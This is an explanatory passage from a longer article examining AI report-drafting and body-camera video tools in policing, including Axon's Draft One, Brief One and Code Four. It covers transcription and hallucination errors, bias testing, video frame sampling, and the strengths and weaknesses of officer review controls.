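> On October 6, 2026, at approximately 9:42 p.m., I, Officer Lowe, conducted a traffic stop for a defective left tail light. [INSERT vehicle description and location]. I requested the driver's license and registration. [INSERT whether the driver provided the documents]. I asked the driver whether he had consumed alcohol. The driver admitted to drinking two beers, then changed his account and claimed to have had one at around 5:00 p.m. [INSERT observations of any signs of impairment]. I noticed a bag in the rear of the vehicle. The driver denied owning it and stated that it belonged to his cousin. I asked for permission to look inside, and the driver did not object. I directed him to exit the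 vehicle. [INSERT results of the search and outcome of the stop].

Lowe cannot submit the report until she has dealt with all four placeholders. The one about impairment gives her a place to record the smell of alcohol, which would otherwise be missing because, as Axon warns in its guide, a draft cannot include anything that nobody said aloud. In Axon's sample, a routine warning for speeding in a school zone produced seven placeholders, including one for how the officer had measured the speed, a detail that a hurried officer might well forget.

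An officer can delete a placeholder instead of filling it in, according to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), which describes a demonstration by a Utah sergeant. A placeholder can also suggest an answer. Axon's sample includes one for the officer's justification for giving a warning instead of a ticket. A similar placeholder about a search would prompt the officer to justify the search after learning what it had found.

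The brackets also appear only where the model has left a gap. The most important sentence in the invented draft, "the driver did not object", has none. The driver shrugged, which the microphone could not pick up, and the model turned the silence into something close to consent. Lowe will look at the brackets first. The sentence may never matter unless she finds drugs in the bag, in which case the legality of the search may depend on it.

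Lowe's partner is also missing from the draft, and she might not think to add him. He stood at the other window and may have seen the passenger push the bag away with his foot, but he never spoke, so he isn't in the transcript. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, argued on the RTI podcast that what people do often tells an officer more than what they say, especially when they are lying. When an officer writes that a man was sweating and looking around, she records an opinion about his honesty. A defense lawyer can't question her about that opinion if the draft leaves it out.

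### Invented and misattributed facts

The draft refers to the driver as "he" although nobody mentioned the driver's sex. Lowe would probably catch that, but she might miss it in a long report with several people. Calder and colleagues list gendered pronouns among the biases that could slip past a person reviewing a generated statement.

AI drafting tools can add false details. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tested a tool called ADA that turned interviews into formal witness statements. One statement contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", though nobody had described the woman in the interview. Descriptions are common in witness statements, so the sentence did not look out of place. In a real case, it could have led police to wrongly rule out a woman with red hair, or helped a defense lawyer discredit an honest witness. Prosecutors in King County, Washington,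 have described a report that wrongly placed an officer at the scene.

In another British case, the invented fact went further, passing through several people into an official decision. In 2025, West Midlands police contributed intelligence to a decision to ban supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. Part of it concerned an earlier game against West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. According to Calder and colleagues, the chief constable wrote that the force had believed the information came from a Google search. Copilot was not drafting from a recording, so the error arose in a different way.

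The more serious mistake in the invented draft starts with the transcript, which attributes both answers about beer to Speaker 2. The passenger's two beers and the driver's one therefore look like one person's conflicting answers, and the model adds "changed his account" to connect them. The model has reported the transcript fairly accurately, but the driver now appears to have lied to the police, which a prosecutor would reasonably read as evidence of guilt.

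### The officer who turned into a frog

The Heber City frog story has also been misattributed, and accounts differ on where it happened and which product was responsible. The earliest version comes from the Park Record, a newspaper in Park City, Utah. In late October 2025, Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a draft from the police department in West Jordan, Utah, where his son-in-law worked. He recalled reading that "the officer turned into a frog", and that a magic book appeared and began granting wishes. He said this happened because "they had, like, 'Harry Potter' on in the background". Heber City had not yet begun its own trial of the software.

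The December FOX 13 News story *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* changed the event's location to Heber City, its date to that same month, and the film to *The Princess and the Frog*. Sergeant Rick Keel told the station that the software had picked up the film, and that "we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". The story is mostly about Code Four, which Heber City was testing, and mentions near the end that the department was also trying Draft One. It does not identify the product that wrote the frog draft.

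Later versions tell the story more confidently but don't give a better source. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) placed the draft in Heber City and named no product. Vice's *An AI Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog* blamed Draft One. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* noted that FOX 13 had changed its headline to feature the frog.

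Two departments could each have had a frog appear in a draft report within a couple of months, but it is more likely that one story moved from West Jordan to Heber City as people repeated it. The product that wrote the draft remains unknown, and the lesson depends on which one it was. Draft One uses only sound, so it cannot distinguish a television from a person in the room. Code Four uses both sound and video, according to the Park Record. If Code Four wrote the draft, adding video did not prevent the mistake.

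Turning off creativity would not have helped in either case. Nothing in a transcript shows that a line of dialogue came from a film, so a model that follows the transcript strictly will include the frog. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that language models can struggle to filter out such background speech. If the same television had been showing a crime drama in which a character shouts that he has a gun, the report could have included a threat that nobody would think odd.

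Heber City kept using AI. Sever told KPCW, a local public radio station that receives money from the city, that the AI's reports were better than the ones his officers had been writing (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). Blind reviewers in a study co-written by Adams found no reliable overall improvement, according to the ACLU of Oregon.

### Omissions, lost hedges and flattened speech

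The invented draft leaves out "nothing since". At 9:42 p.m., a driver who had one beer around five and nothing afterward is probably sober, so those words are the most useful thing she said in her own defense. A summary of this length has room for them, but a draft that cuts nine-tenths of a conversation has to omit many such remarks, and the model cannot predict which one will matter at trial.

Officers leave things out of their own reports too. Josh Weishar, a Heber City sergeant who used Draft One during the trial, told the Park Record that its drafts usually had more detail than he would have written, because an officer typing from memory records only the key facts. Calder and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest that using a tool may prompt police to look harder for omissions. But an officer tends to leave out what seemed unimportant at the scene and can later explain why, whereas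 nobody can explain why the software dropped "nothing since".

The model's safety features may cause some omissions. Commercial models often avoid offensive language, and Calder and colleagues warn that a model could remove or soften a witness's profanity. Exact words can be part of the offense, as in a threat, and an officer's words during an arrest may matter if the defendant is charged with resisting.

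When a driver said of a bag, "I think it might be my cousin's", the draft reported that the driver "stated that it belonged to his cousin". If the bag turns out to belong to the passenger, the draft makes the driver look like a liar for what was only a guess. People hedge constantly in conversation, and a confident summary sounds more professional, so this error is easy to make and hard to notice. It rarely produces a memorable case, because finding it requires checking a normal-looking sentence against the recording.

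Quinn learned in police intelligence work to keep asking how he knew something, whether an informant with an agenda had said it or an officer had seen it. He worries that software that puts everything together "without qualification" can give a rumor the same weight as an observation. Draft One's notes box adds to this problem. If Lowe types that she smelled alcohol, the model puts her memory into the same paragraph as the transcribed speech, and a reader can't tell which details came from the recording. According to FOX 13 News, Code Four's draft of a staged stop included timestamps, which would at least let a reader find the passage and check it.

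Calder and colleagues describe two further effects on style. A generated account can remove the emotion from a victim's words, so that a frightened woman sounds as if she were making a routine report. It can also make two officers' statements about the same incident nearly identical. Police statements are already formulaic, but a defense lawyer could use a matching pair to suggest that the officers colluded.

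### Loaded wording and racial bias

The sentence "The driver admitted to drinking two beers, then changed his account and claimed to have had one" reports the same facts as "The driver said he had two beers, then said he had one", but it sounds like an accusation. Words such as "admitted" and "claimed" are common in police reports, so a model trained to write in that style is likely to use them.

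It is uncertain whether models make this habit worse. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), generative AI tends to strengthen the sentiment of a text in either direction, so a summary of incident reports could amplify slight biases in the original language. Calder and colleagues are similarly concerned that a model could copy victim-blaming phrases from its training data or from officers' own statements.

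Axon compared 60 narratives that officers wrote alone with 60 that began as Draft One drafts, and found that the Draft One narratives used significantly fewer "very active" words, such as "run", to describe the suspect. Axon concluded that the drafts may better protect the presumption of innocence. That is plausible, but the count can't establish it. If a suspect ran, "ran" is the correct word. The count would also miss loaded wording such as "admitted", "claimed" and "changed his account", which doesn't describe physical action. When a loaded word does appear in a finished report, it is often impossible to know whether the officer or the AI chose it. EFF investigated Draft One and found no record that would show which of them had introduced biased language.

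Axon also ran two internal tests for racial bias, both on 382 sample reports. In the first, it took each transcript and changed a single word, the suspect's race, to Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or a neutral term. In the second, it used transcripts that did not mention race and grouped them by the race recorded in the report's form fields. Both tests measured whether the draft was consistent with the transcript, whether it included all the relevant facts, and how many incriminating words it used about the suspect (such as "fled" instead of "left", or "punched" instead of "pushed"). Axon found no statistically significant difference between races on any measure.

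Changing one word is a good way to isolate its effect, and 382 reports should be enough to reveal a large effect. But models may be most careful when race is mentioned. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how urgently 11 language models would send police to various incidents. Explicit mentions of race had the smallest average effect of the three kinds of demographic cue tested. In the most racially loaded scenario, describing the suspect as a Black man led 7 of the 11 models to assign less urgency in English. Although the study tested dispatch decisions, it suggests that naming a suspect's race may reveal little about how a model treats that person in other ways.

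*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested language models on texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Training with human feedback, which makes models avoid openly racist statements, widened the gap between what they said about Black people and how they judged the dialect. The models it tested are now old, and the study asked them for judgments that a report-drafting tool does not have to make. Still, a model that draws conclusions from how a person talks could, for the same reason, write that the person "claimed" something rather than "said" it.

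Axon's second test could in principle detect this, because it included whatever words people had used. But its groups also differed in incidents, officers and neighborhoods, any of which could hide an effect of dialect or create a false one. In both tests, Axon checked the drafts against the transcript, so a draft that repeated a speech recognizer's error would have counted as consistent. Speech recognizers have misheard Black speakers more often.

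The published account of these tests is a few paragraphs in the 2024 blog post, which don't give the size of the differences or the margin of error. Axon promised more detailed reports at the time. The Park Record looked for them in late 2025 and could not find any.

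## Summarizing and searching the video itself

Officer Lowe's camera recorded the driver's shrug, and her partner's may have recorded the passenger pushing the bag away with his foot. Neither movement appears in the draft report, because Draft One works from audio. A lawyer could find both by watching the recordings, but few lawyers have time to watch everything. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long London trial in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage, and officers reported that prosecutors often could not view it.

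Vendors also sell tools for reviewing body-camera footage. Some summarize the transcript, some search the images, and some combine the footage with the rest of the case file. The tools miss different things, depending mostly on whether they process the sound, the picture or both.

### Summaries and key moments from the transcript

Axon's main tool for summarizing and searching footage is Brief One, released in late 2025. According to Axon (2025), the software writes a short summary of a recording's transcript and identifies moments of interest, such as a field sobriety test or the reading of Miranda rights, the warning police must give before questioning someone in custody. The user can check any of these moments by clicking through to the transcript or the video.

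A summary of Lowe's stop might say that the driver gave conflicting accounts of her drinking. A prosecutor who clicked through to the transcript would find both answers labeled Speaker 2 and think the summary was right. The prosecutor would hear two voices only by listening to the recording. Clicking also helps check only the statements that are in the summary, so if the software left out "nothing since", the prosecutor would have nothing to click on.

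In July 2026, Axon (2026) announced Lead Lock, a chat tool that answers investigators' questions about up to 200 items of evidence in a case and cites a source for each answer. It accepts documents, audio and "video that can be transcribed", and it flags inconsistencies between statements. This could reveal that a witness changed an important detail between interviews, but the tool could also flag the two answers about beer as inconsistent and cite a transcript that seems to prove it.

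Axon was also testing AI Case Search, which looks for weapons, vehicles, clothing and drug paraphernalia across a case. It is unclear how much it relies on the images in a video. Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description* for Brief One describes its search as covering images, documents and "transcript-backed audio and video", but one of its sample queries is for video of the defendant holding a firearm. If the search relies on transcripts, it could miss a recording that shows a gun nobody mentions.

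### Searching the images for clothing and bags

Attribute Search does use the images. Axon offered it from April 2026 to customers in the United States and Canada on request (Axon, 2026). An investigator types a phrase such as "black hoodie" or "purple backpack", and the software returns thumbnails of people, ranked by how well they match. Clicking one opens the video at that moment.

Axon has not described the method in detail, but image search usually works by turning pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. A model trained on captioned pictures gives a picture and a phrase similar lists when the phrase describes the picture. The software then calculates how similar they are:

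similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the picture's list and b is the phrase's list. To get a · b, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom of the fraction adjusts for the size of the numbers, so a perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated pair scores about 0.

Sorting by similarity always puts some picture first, even if nobody in the footage wore a black hoodie. The best match might then be a man in a navy jacket under a yellow street light. Axon attaches a confidence score to each result, but the investigator still has to decide whether the person in the picture is the right one.

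Mustafa and Husain's work on knives suggests how much poor images affect this kind of search. Their system, KnifeHunter, which British police use, compares a photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue of 543 types and returns a ranked list. Its mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches are nearer the top of the list, was 86.5% for moderately difficult photographs and 65.3% for a harder set with poor lighting, clutter or odd angles. Many of the harder photographs came from real investigations. Searching for clothing is a different problem, but shaky night footage from a chest-mounted camera is likely to resemble the harder set. Axon's descriptions of Attribute Search include no comparable figure.

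For some customers, Axon reviews searches after removing names and other identifying details. It can see which result a user clicked, or that the user gave up, but it promises never to look at the evidence. It can therefore learn that users are abandoning searches for backpacks, but not whether a user clicked on the right person or whether the software missed someone.

The search does not use faces. Axon's *Smart Detection* describes a related feature that uses object detection to find people without identifying them. Axon (2026) extended that feature in August to video from other sources, including surveillance cameras. Searching without faces protects privacy less than it may appear to, because people usually wear the same clothes all evening. An investigator could follow a red jacket through several officers' recordings and then identify its wearer from a single traffic stop.

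### How a model reads video

To describe events, a model processes a sequence of frames, usually a small sample taken from the video at regular intervals. The software divides each frame into small squares, and a neural network turns the squares into lists of numbers, called tokens, in the same form that the language model uses for fragments of words. The model receives these tokens in order, along with the sound or transcript and the user's question, and writes its answer the same way it writes a draft report. It can therefore hallucinate about images too, for example by describing handcuffs that aren't in the footage because arrests usually involve them.

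The number of frames matters most for quick movements. If the driver's shrug lasted half a second and the camera recorded 30 frames a second, the shrug would span 15 frames.

| Frames sampled per second | Frames from one hour | Frames showing the shrug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | none or one, equally likely |
| 2 | 7,200 | one |
| 4 | 14,400 | two |
| 30 | 108,000 | 15 |

At one frame per second, the shrug falls between two sampled frames half the time. The chance of catching any movement is its length in seconds multiplied by the frames per second, up to a maximum of 1. Even a frame that catches the shrug shows only a woman with raised shoulders, and the model would have to guess whether she was answering the question or cold.

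The same problem arises in determining whether a suspect reached toward his waistband or into it. A single still image might show a hand near a belt, but it takes at least two frames to show which way the hand was moving. Only a rate of at least four frames per second guarantees two frames of a half-second movement.

Vendors sample frames because processing every one would be expensive. If each frame takes 250 tokens, an hour of video at one frame per second takes 900,000 tokens, close to the one million that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts at once. At 30 frames per second, it would take 27 million.

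Long recordings also have to be split. Mustafa and Husain gave their models two minutes at a time. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), whose team included staff of the Rochester police in New York, used 30-second windows of sound and video. Splitting can separate an officer's order from the moment when someone obeys or resists it.

OmniEye stores a description of each window in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, it finds the windows whose descriptions seem relevant, and the model must process that footage again before citing it. This is a good safeguard against false descriptions, but if the first description omitted the passenger's foot, a search for the foot would probably never bring up that window for a second check.

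### Code Four and INSIGHTS

Code Four's report-writing software uses both images and sound. In their pitch to investors and customers, the founders said it turns each recording into searchable text with a timeline of key frames (selected still images). A detective could ask for every time a particular suspect handled a weapon and go straight to the frames.

INSIGHTS, the company's investigation product, adds data extracted from phones, call logs, jail calls and police records. *The operating system the modern detective never had*, a sponsored article by Code Four cofounder Cheng on the police news site Police1, describes a detective putting all of these into one folder and asking which phone numbers overlap, or whom a suspect calls after each incident. The software extracts names, places and numbers, builds a timeline, and can draft a warrant application from the same material.

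Cheng writes that INSIGHTS examines video "frame by frame" with the company's own models, but he doesn't give a sampling rate. His hypothetical detective has three days of body-camera video, which would be about 7.8 million frames at 30 per second. A small program that only detects objects might process them all at a reasonable cost, but having a large model describe each one would cost far more. *Code Four Solutions for the Public Sector*, from Code Four's reseller Carahsoft, lists automatic object detection and event tagging. But detecting a gun is much easier than working out who was holding it and whether they pointed it at someone.

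The article's four examples of INSIGHTS in use concern online and platform records in Chicago, old case files in Washington state, jail calls in Alameda County, California, and phone data in Utah. None involves analyzing video. According to BizFayetteville, the police department in Fayetteville, North Carolina, tested Code Four for about six months, then offered it to all patrol officers and detectives without requiring them to use it. The wider rollout suggests officers found it useful, but doesn't show that it describes video accurately.

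Combining sources can expose errors or spread them. If the transcript attributes a threat to the wrong man, his phone records might show that he was somewhere else. But the misattributed threat could also enter the timeline and then the warrant application, where a judge would read a paragraph that seemed to rest on several kinds of evidence.

### Tests on police footage

The public evidence for the accuracy of Brief One, Attribute Search and INSIGHTS consists of vendors' claims and customers' testimonials. Researchers have tested other video models on police footage, and those models performed poorly enough that buyers should ask for more evidence.

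Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models failed to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun, in one case out of four. Olga Russakovsky, the computer scientist who led the research, said the models learn from staged, well-lit video, while real body-camera footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. Handcuffing usually takes several seconds and happens close to the camera, so a model that misses it is unlikely to do better with a quick reach toward a pocket.

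Mustafa and Husain tested how well four systems could find events such as searches, restraint and Taser use in their 27 British recordings. Their own system, which combined several models, did best, with an F1 score of 63.1 out of 100. F1 balances the share of real events a system finds against the share of its reported events that are correct. Gemini scored 60.6, and the other two scored about 50.

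The share of reported events that the recording did not support is more worrying. It was 13.6% for the researchers' system, 14.2% for Gemini, and 29.5% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, the only general-purpose model in the test that a police force could run on its own computers. Adding sound helped the researchers' system find events but barely reduced the unsupported ones. All four systems did worse on recordings longer than five minutes and worst on recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where F1 scores fell to between 38 and 50.

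As with the transcription results, the severe incidents may make the systems look worse than they would on ordinary footage, but the answer key may make them look better than they are. Human annotators built it by correcting and adding to a list of events proposed by two other AI models. An event that AI models tend to miss could therefore be missing from the answer key too, and a system's failure to find it would not count as an error.

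Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) write in *BodyCam-VQA*, a collaboration between Axon and Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, that current models frequently overlook important details, including evidence and nuances in how officers and suspects interact. They propose having software generate questions about the footage to guide the description, which should make it fuller if the questions are the right ones.

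Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person use the footage to check every output that enters a record. They acknowledge that this might shift the work rather than reduce it. Their systems processed a minute of video in less than 39 seconds, but the researchers did not measure how long the checking would take.

### Screening officers' conduct

Supervisors use similar software to decide which recordings to watch. Axon says the average agency generates 500 to 2,000 body-camera videos a day, and it sells supervisors a tool for reviewing them called Priority Ranked Video Audit. Truleo's original product also does this screening. Its speech recognition did well in the test by a mostly Axon team, but an accurate transcript doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment of conduct. Mustafa and Husain cite a system that two American departments used routinely to analyze body-camera audio, though no one had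 assessed its accuracy.

The most direct comparison with human judgment comes from *Artificial intelligence in police research*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*. It revisited a randomized trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach, in which some officers trained immediately and others a year later. Human coders had watched hundreds of clips from before and after the training and found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation, less likely to repeat commands, and slightly more empathetic.

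For the new study, the researchers ran the same footage through TrustStat, a commercial program that rates officers on respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. The program had no information about which officers had taken the training. It scored trained officers higher on respect, calm and tone, which supports the same broad conclusion that the training helped.

The details matched less well. Officers whom the coders saw repeating commands got lower scores for respect. The correlation was −0.38, so the coders' measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the scores. For empathy and respect, the figure is about 5%. The AI analysis found no significant effect of training on any of the three behaviors that the coders had found to improve. Its clarity score rose when officers gave more commands, so a supervisor who took it as a measure of good communication could reward the wrong officers.

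Polis Solutions also has a conflict of interest, because it makes TrustStat and sold the training that the trial evaluated. When the researchers asked how TrustStat calculates its scores, the company refused to say, citing trade secrets. The researchers concluded that such tools are best used as a first pass to find patterns worth investigating.

In New York, researchers used AI to study whether police stops were lawful. A court approved the project in 2021, and it covered about 4,600 recorded encounters, according to the Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. Models distinguished lower-level encounters from Level 3 stops, which legally require reasonable suspicion, with 72 to 91% accuracy, or 90 to 280 mistakes per 1,000 encounters. This may be accurate enough for choosing which videos an oversight team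 watches first, but it is much too inaccurate for deciding whether a particular officer broke the law.

*AI for Research* explains that these models worked from transcripts. Transcripts are useful for identifying stops because much of what makes an encounter a stop is in the officer's words. They are much less useful for questions about force, since an officer can speak politely while using force.

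Screening also changes officers' incentives. Former police officer Jillian Snider, of the think tank R Street Institute, said in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* that software which recognizes and rewards de-escalation could make officers more willing to wear cameras. That seems likely, and the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* suggests supervisors could use good examples in training. But officers who know software scores their words may learn the phrases that score well. A supervisor who watches only low-scoring videos would then miss officers who speak well and behave badly, so departments should also review some recordings at random.

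### When nobody watches

Whether a summary does harm depends partly on what it replaces. Jonathan Eisenrich of the district attorney's office in Brazos County, Texas, told Axon that a case could include hundreds of jail calls of 10 to 15 minutes each, and that his office could never listen to them all. According to Axon's *From Hours to Minutes*, the office now uploads every call to Brief One and uses the summaries to decide which calls are useful. Since nobody would have heard most of those calls, the summaries probably help the office find more evidence, including evidence that helps the defendant.

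The case for summaries is weaker when they replace viewing that people used to do. Axon quotes the prosecutor's office in Horry County, South Carolina, as saying that reviewing a case had become four times faster, falling from an hour to 15 to 20 minutes, though those times work out to three to four times faster. The office does not say in the quotation whether anyone checked what staff missed in the quicker reviews.

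In Lowe's case, a quick review might catch one important detail and miss another. If Brief One marked the request to search the bag as a key moment, the prosecutor might click on it and see the shrug, which the police report leaves out. But the prosecutor would probably not hear "nothing since", which came a few lines earlier. Prosecutors have to disclose evidence that favors the defendant, which is hard to do when they work from a summary that omits it.

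A summary based on officers' words can also misrepresent what the video shows. In 2018, Chicago police shot and killed Harith Augustus, a licensed gun owner. According to Blackstonian's *The problem with police body cameras*, the body-camera footage did not show him threatening the officers, but it recorded one of them saying, "Shots fired at the police." The account that followed treated Augustus as the offender. Dashboard-camera video released 13 months later cast doubt on whether he had ever drawn his gun. No AI summary was involved, but a tool working from the transcript would very likely have made the officer's statement the key moment of the recording.

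Defense lawyers can use the same technology to look for what others missed. Axon sells Brief One to public defenders as well as prosecutors, and JusticeText makes software for defense lawyers that transcribes recordings and lets them search the text. A defender has the advantage of knowing the client's side of the story. If Lowe's driver tells her lawyer that she had her last drink hours before the stop, the lawyer can search for "since" or "five" and find her answer in seconds. If the search finds nothing, the lawyer should still listen to the recording, because speech recognition often makes more errors with drivers' speech than with officers'.

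Yu (2019) advised defense lawyers to learn how body-camera systems work, since some of their features can reveal new evidence. That advice is less useful when lawyers have limited access to the evidence. Mustafa and Husain point out that the police hold the footage, the AI's output and the logs, while defendants see only what they receive through disclosure. An investigator with Attribute Search can look for a black hoodie across the department's whole library of recordings, but a defense lawyer usually receives only the recordings from the client's case. If another officer's camera filmed a different man in a black hoodie two streets away, the lawyer would have to persuade the police to run the search or a judge to order it.

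## The officer's review and signature

To deal with all of these errors, vendors and police departments rely on the officer to read the draft, correct it and take responsibility for it. The Boulder Police Department in Colorado tells residents that Draft One narratives can contain mistakes and that officers must sign off on a draft's accuracy before using it. Axon has built several controls into the software to make officers read the draft before they sign it, and each department decides how strict most of these controls are.

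### The controls in Draft One

Axon sets out five main controls in its May 2026 guide.

| Control | How it works | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | The officer types their name under a statement before submitting the report or copying the whole draft | On, though the department can reword the statement |
| INSERT placeholders | The software rejects a report that still contains one | On |
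| Planted errors | The software adds absurd sentences, which the officer must delete | Off |
| Minimum change | The officer must change 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, or sees a warning | Off |
| Blocked incidents | The software refuses to draft for certain incident types, charge levels or arrests | Blocks felonies and arrests |

In the standard acknowledgment, the officer declares that they have reviewed the report in detail and made any necessary edits, that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events," and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. Sergeant Gilmore in Oklahoma City would have had trouble signing that, because his draft included a car color he did not remember hearing. The Boulder police say one benefit of a draft is that it can include details the officer may have forgotten. An officer can keep such a detail honestly by writing where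 it came from ("another officer said the car was red"), but the software does not require this.

Officers may also sign too early. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* that officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, edit it there and transfer the text to the records system. Draft One requires a signature before an officer can copy a whole draft, so officers who work this way declare their edits finished before making them. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, without signing.

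The planted errors are meant to catch officers who don't read the draft at all. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a convict sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. The errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, so an officer who read the preview carefully has to read the text again. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as admitting to "not-great feedback" and saying that most agencies would not use the feature. In Colorado, Arvada and Westminster switched it off, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge use it.

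Departments that decline to have obvious errors planted in drafts may not be losing much. A squirrel stands out even to someone who is skimming, whereas a mistaken "the driver did not object" looks like the rest of the report. Planting plausible errors, such as a wrong street name, would better test whether officers read the draft. But if an officer missed one, it would put a false fact into the record, and perhaps into the officer's memory.

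The block on felonies and arrests depends on the officer's own answers about the incident. If the software won't draft a felony report, the officer can go back, choose "misdemeanor" and get a draft. According to Axon's researchers, the model doesn't use these answers, so a false one would not make the draft worse. The audit trail records the first attempt and the change, so a supervisor who checked it could discover the switch. In many departments, officers have no need to switch. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying in 2024 that agencies and district attorneys were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most agencies with Draft One at the time were using it on all incidents.

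### Meeting the minimum-change rule without checking anything

The minimum-change rule looks like the most demanding of the controls, but an officer can satisfy it without checking the draft. Suppose a department sets the minimum at 10%, and an officer has a 400-word draft with five placeholders. The officer has to change 40 words. Axon counts the text that an officer types in place of an INSERT placeholder, so five answers of eight words each are enough:

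5 × 8 = 40 = 10% of 400

An officer could meet the requirement with five answers such as "The vehicle was a blue 2015 Ford Focus" without checking any sentence that the software wrote. All five may be accurate and useful, and the officer would have had to supply them anyway.

In a long draft, higher thresholds are harder to meet just by filling in placeholders. At 40%, the same officer would need 160 words, or 32 per placeholder. It is easier in a short draft. Officer Lowe's draft of the traffic stop has about 130 words, including its four placeholders, so the strictest setting would require 52 changed words. Lowe could meet it by filling each placeholder with 13 words, without editing the statement that the driver "changed his account".

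Axon also counts words that the officer moves or deletes, so switching two paragraphs or cutting a driver's explanation could meet the rule. Axon sensibly doesn't count deleting planted errors or the original placeholder text.

The rule can also obstruct a careful officer. Lowe could correct the most important sentence in her draft by changing only a few words, replacing "did not object" with "shrugged". An officer who checked a 400-word draft against the recording and found it accurate would have to change 40 correct words to submit it. Departments can avoid this by choosing the version that only warns officers, but an officer who hasn't read the draft can ignore the warning.

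### How departments set the controls

In 2025, EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies it believed were using Draft One, asking for their settings and other documents. Some agencies replied that the settings were exempt from disclosure, so residents there cannot find out which controls their police have switched on.

The agencies that answered had made different choices. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, a stricter limit than Axon's default. Many of the reports it released were about mental health calls and domestic disputes. In Campbell, California, a screenshot of the settings showed the default acknowledgment, officer narration and a disclosure footer switched on, but EFF did not list planted errors among the selected options. Frederick, which uses planted errors, had turned off the automatic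 disclosure that AI drafted the report. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers a Mother Jones investigation by Tekendra Parmar, who obtained documents showing that other departments had also switched off such disclosures.

More importantly, EFF found that nobody could check whether the controls worked. At the time, Draft One did not keep the original AI draft, so a police chief could not compare it with the finished report to see whether officers were correcting errors or just approving the text. EFF also found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that let officers bypass the controls on at least three occasions.

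Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a voluntary program for departments in which Axon uses a language model to compare drafts with submitted reports and summarize what officers corrected, deleted or added, with personal details removed. Axon wants to use the results to improve the drafts. The results could also show whether officers mostly fill in blanks or often correct what the software wrote about a suspect, which is what EFF wanted to know.

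### Reviewing a draft without the video

Draft One normally displays the recording and its transcript beside the draft, so an officer can check a doubtful sentence more quickly than with a separate word processor. But a department can let officers use Draft One without letting them open the recording.

In March 2026, Axon introduced a separate permission for viewing video and images and hearing audio. It is off by default for new user roles. Officers in those roles can still read the transcript and generate a draft from it, but they cannot watch or listen to the recording until an administrator turns the permission on.

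If Lowe had such a role, she could check her draft only against the transcript, which contains the same mistake about who drank two beers. She would have to remember who drank them to notice the mistake.

A department might have a good reason to restrict viewing. The ACLU argues that officers should give their own account before they see any video, so that the recording does not replace what they remember. But that argument depends on the officer writing the account. If an officer reads an AI draft first and sees no video, the draft has already influenced the officer's memory, and the officer lacks the best way to check the draft.

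### Why a reviewer misses errors

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. On the RTI International podcast, Christian Quinn compared it to following a navigation app down a road you suspect is wrong, because you assume the app knows something you don't. He expects police to check drafts closely while the software is new and then become complacent. A usually accurate tool encourages this, since an officer who has found no errors in the last 20 drafts has little reason to examine the next one.

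Good prose makes careless review more likely. Anthony Berghammer described the temptation to skim a report because it "reads better than anything I could write". Spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences are signs that the writer was in a hurry, but a language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones.

Officers are also often tired when they review. Ian Adams said that one agency had approached him because its officers were so busy with calls that they held their reports until the end of the shift, then finished them on overtime. In departments that use Draft One with another company's records system, officers also have a reason to finish in one sitting, because the edited draft exists only in a browser tab and closing the tab deletes the work.

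Review can catch errors under good conditions. In a demonstration for Westword, Arvada officer Craig Smith took a report of a stolen car from an intern who played the victim. The draft misspelled the victim's surname, "Martines", as "Martinez" and turned a vape pen into a "bank pen". Smith caught both errors and finished editing within ten minutes. But he had only just finished the conversation, which lasted seven and a half minutes and involved one other person, and a journalist was watching him. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, warned police that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review", and a wrong letter in a surname seems a likely example.

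Missing facts are harder to catch than false ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal drafting, notes that a reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in a text shows what it leaves out. Finding an omission requires redoing the original work. Officers have an advantage over lawyers because they were at the scene and may notice that something is missing. But *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* warns that officers are unlikely to fix transcription mistakes because they will not remember the whole conversation. Checking the text against a half-hour recording takes about half an hour, which would use up most or all of the time the software might save.

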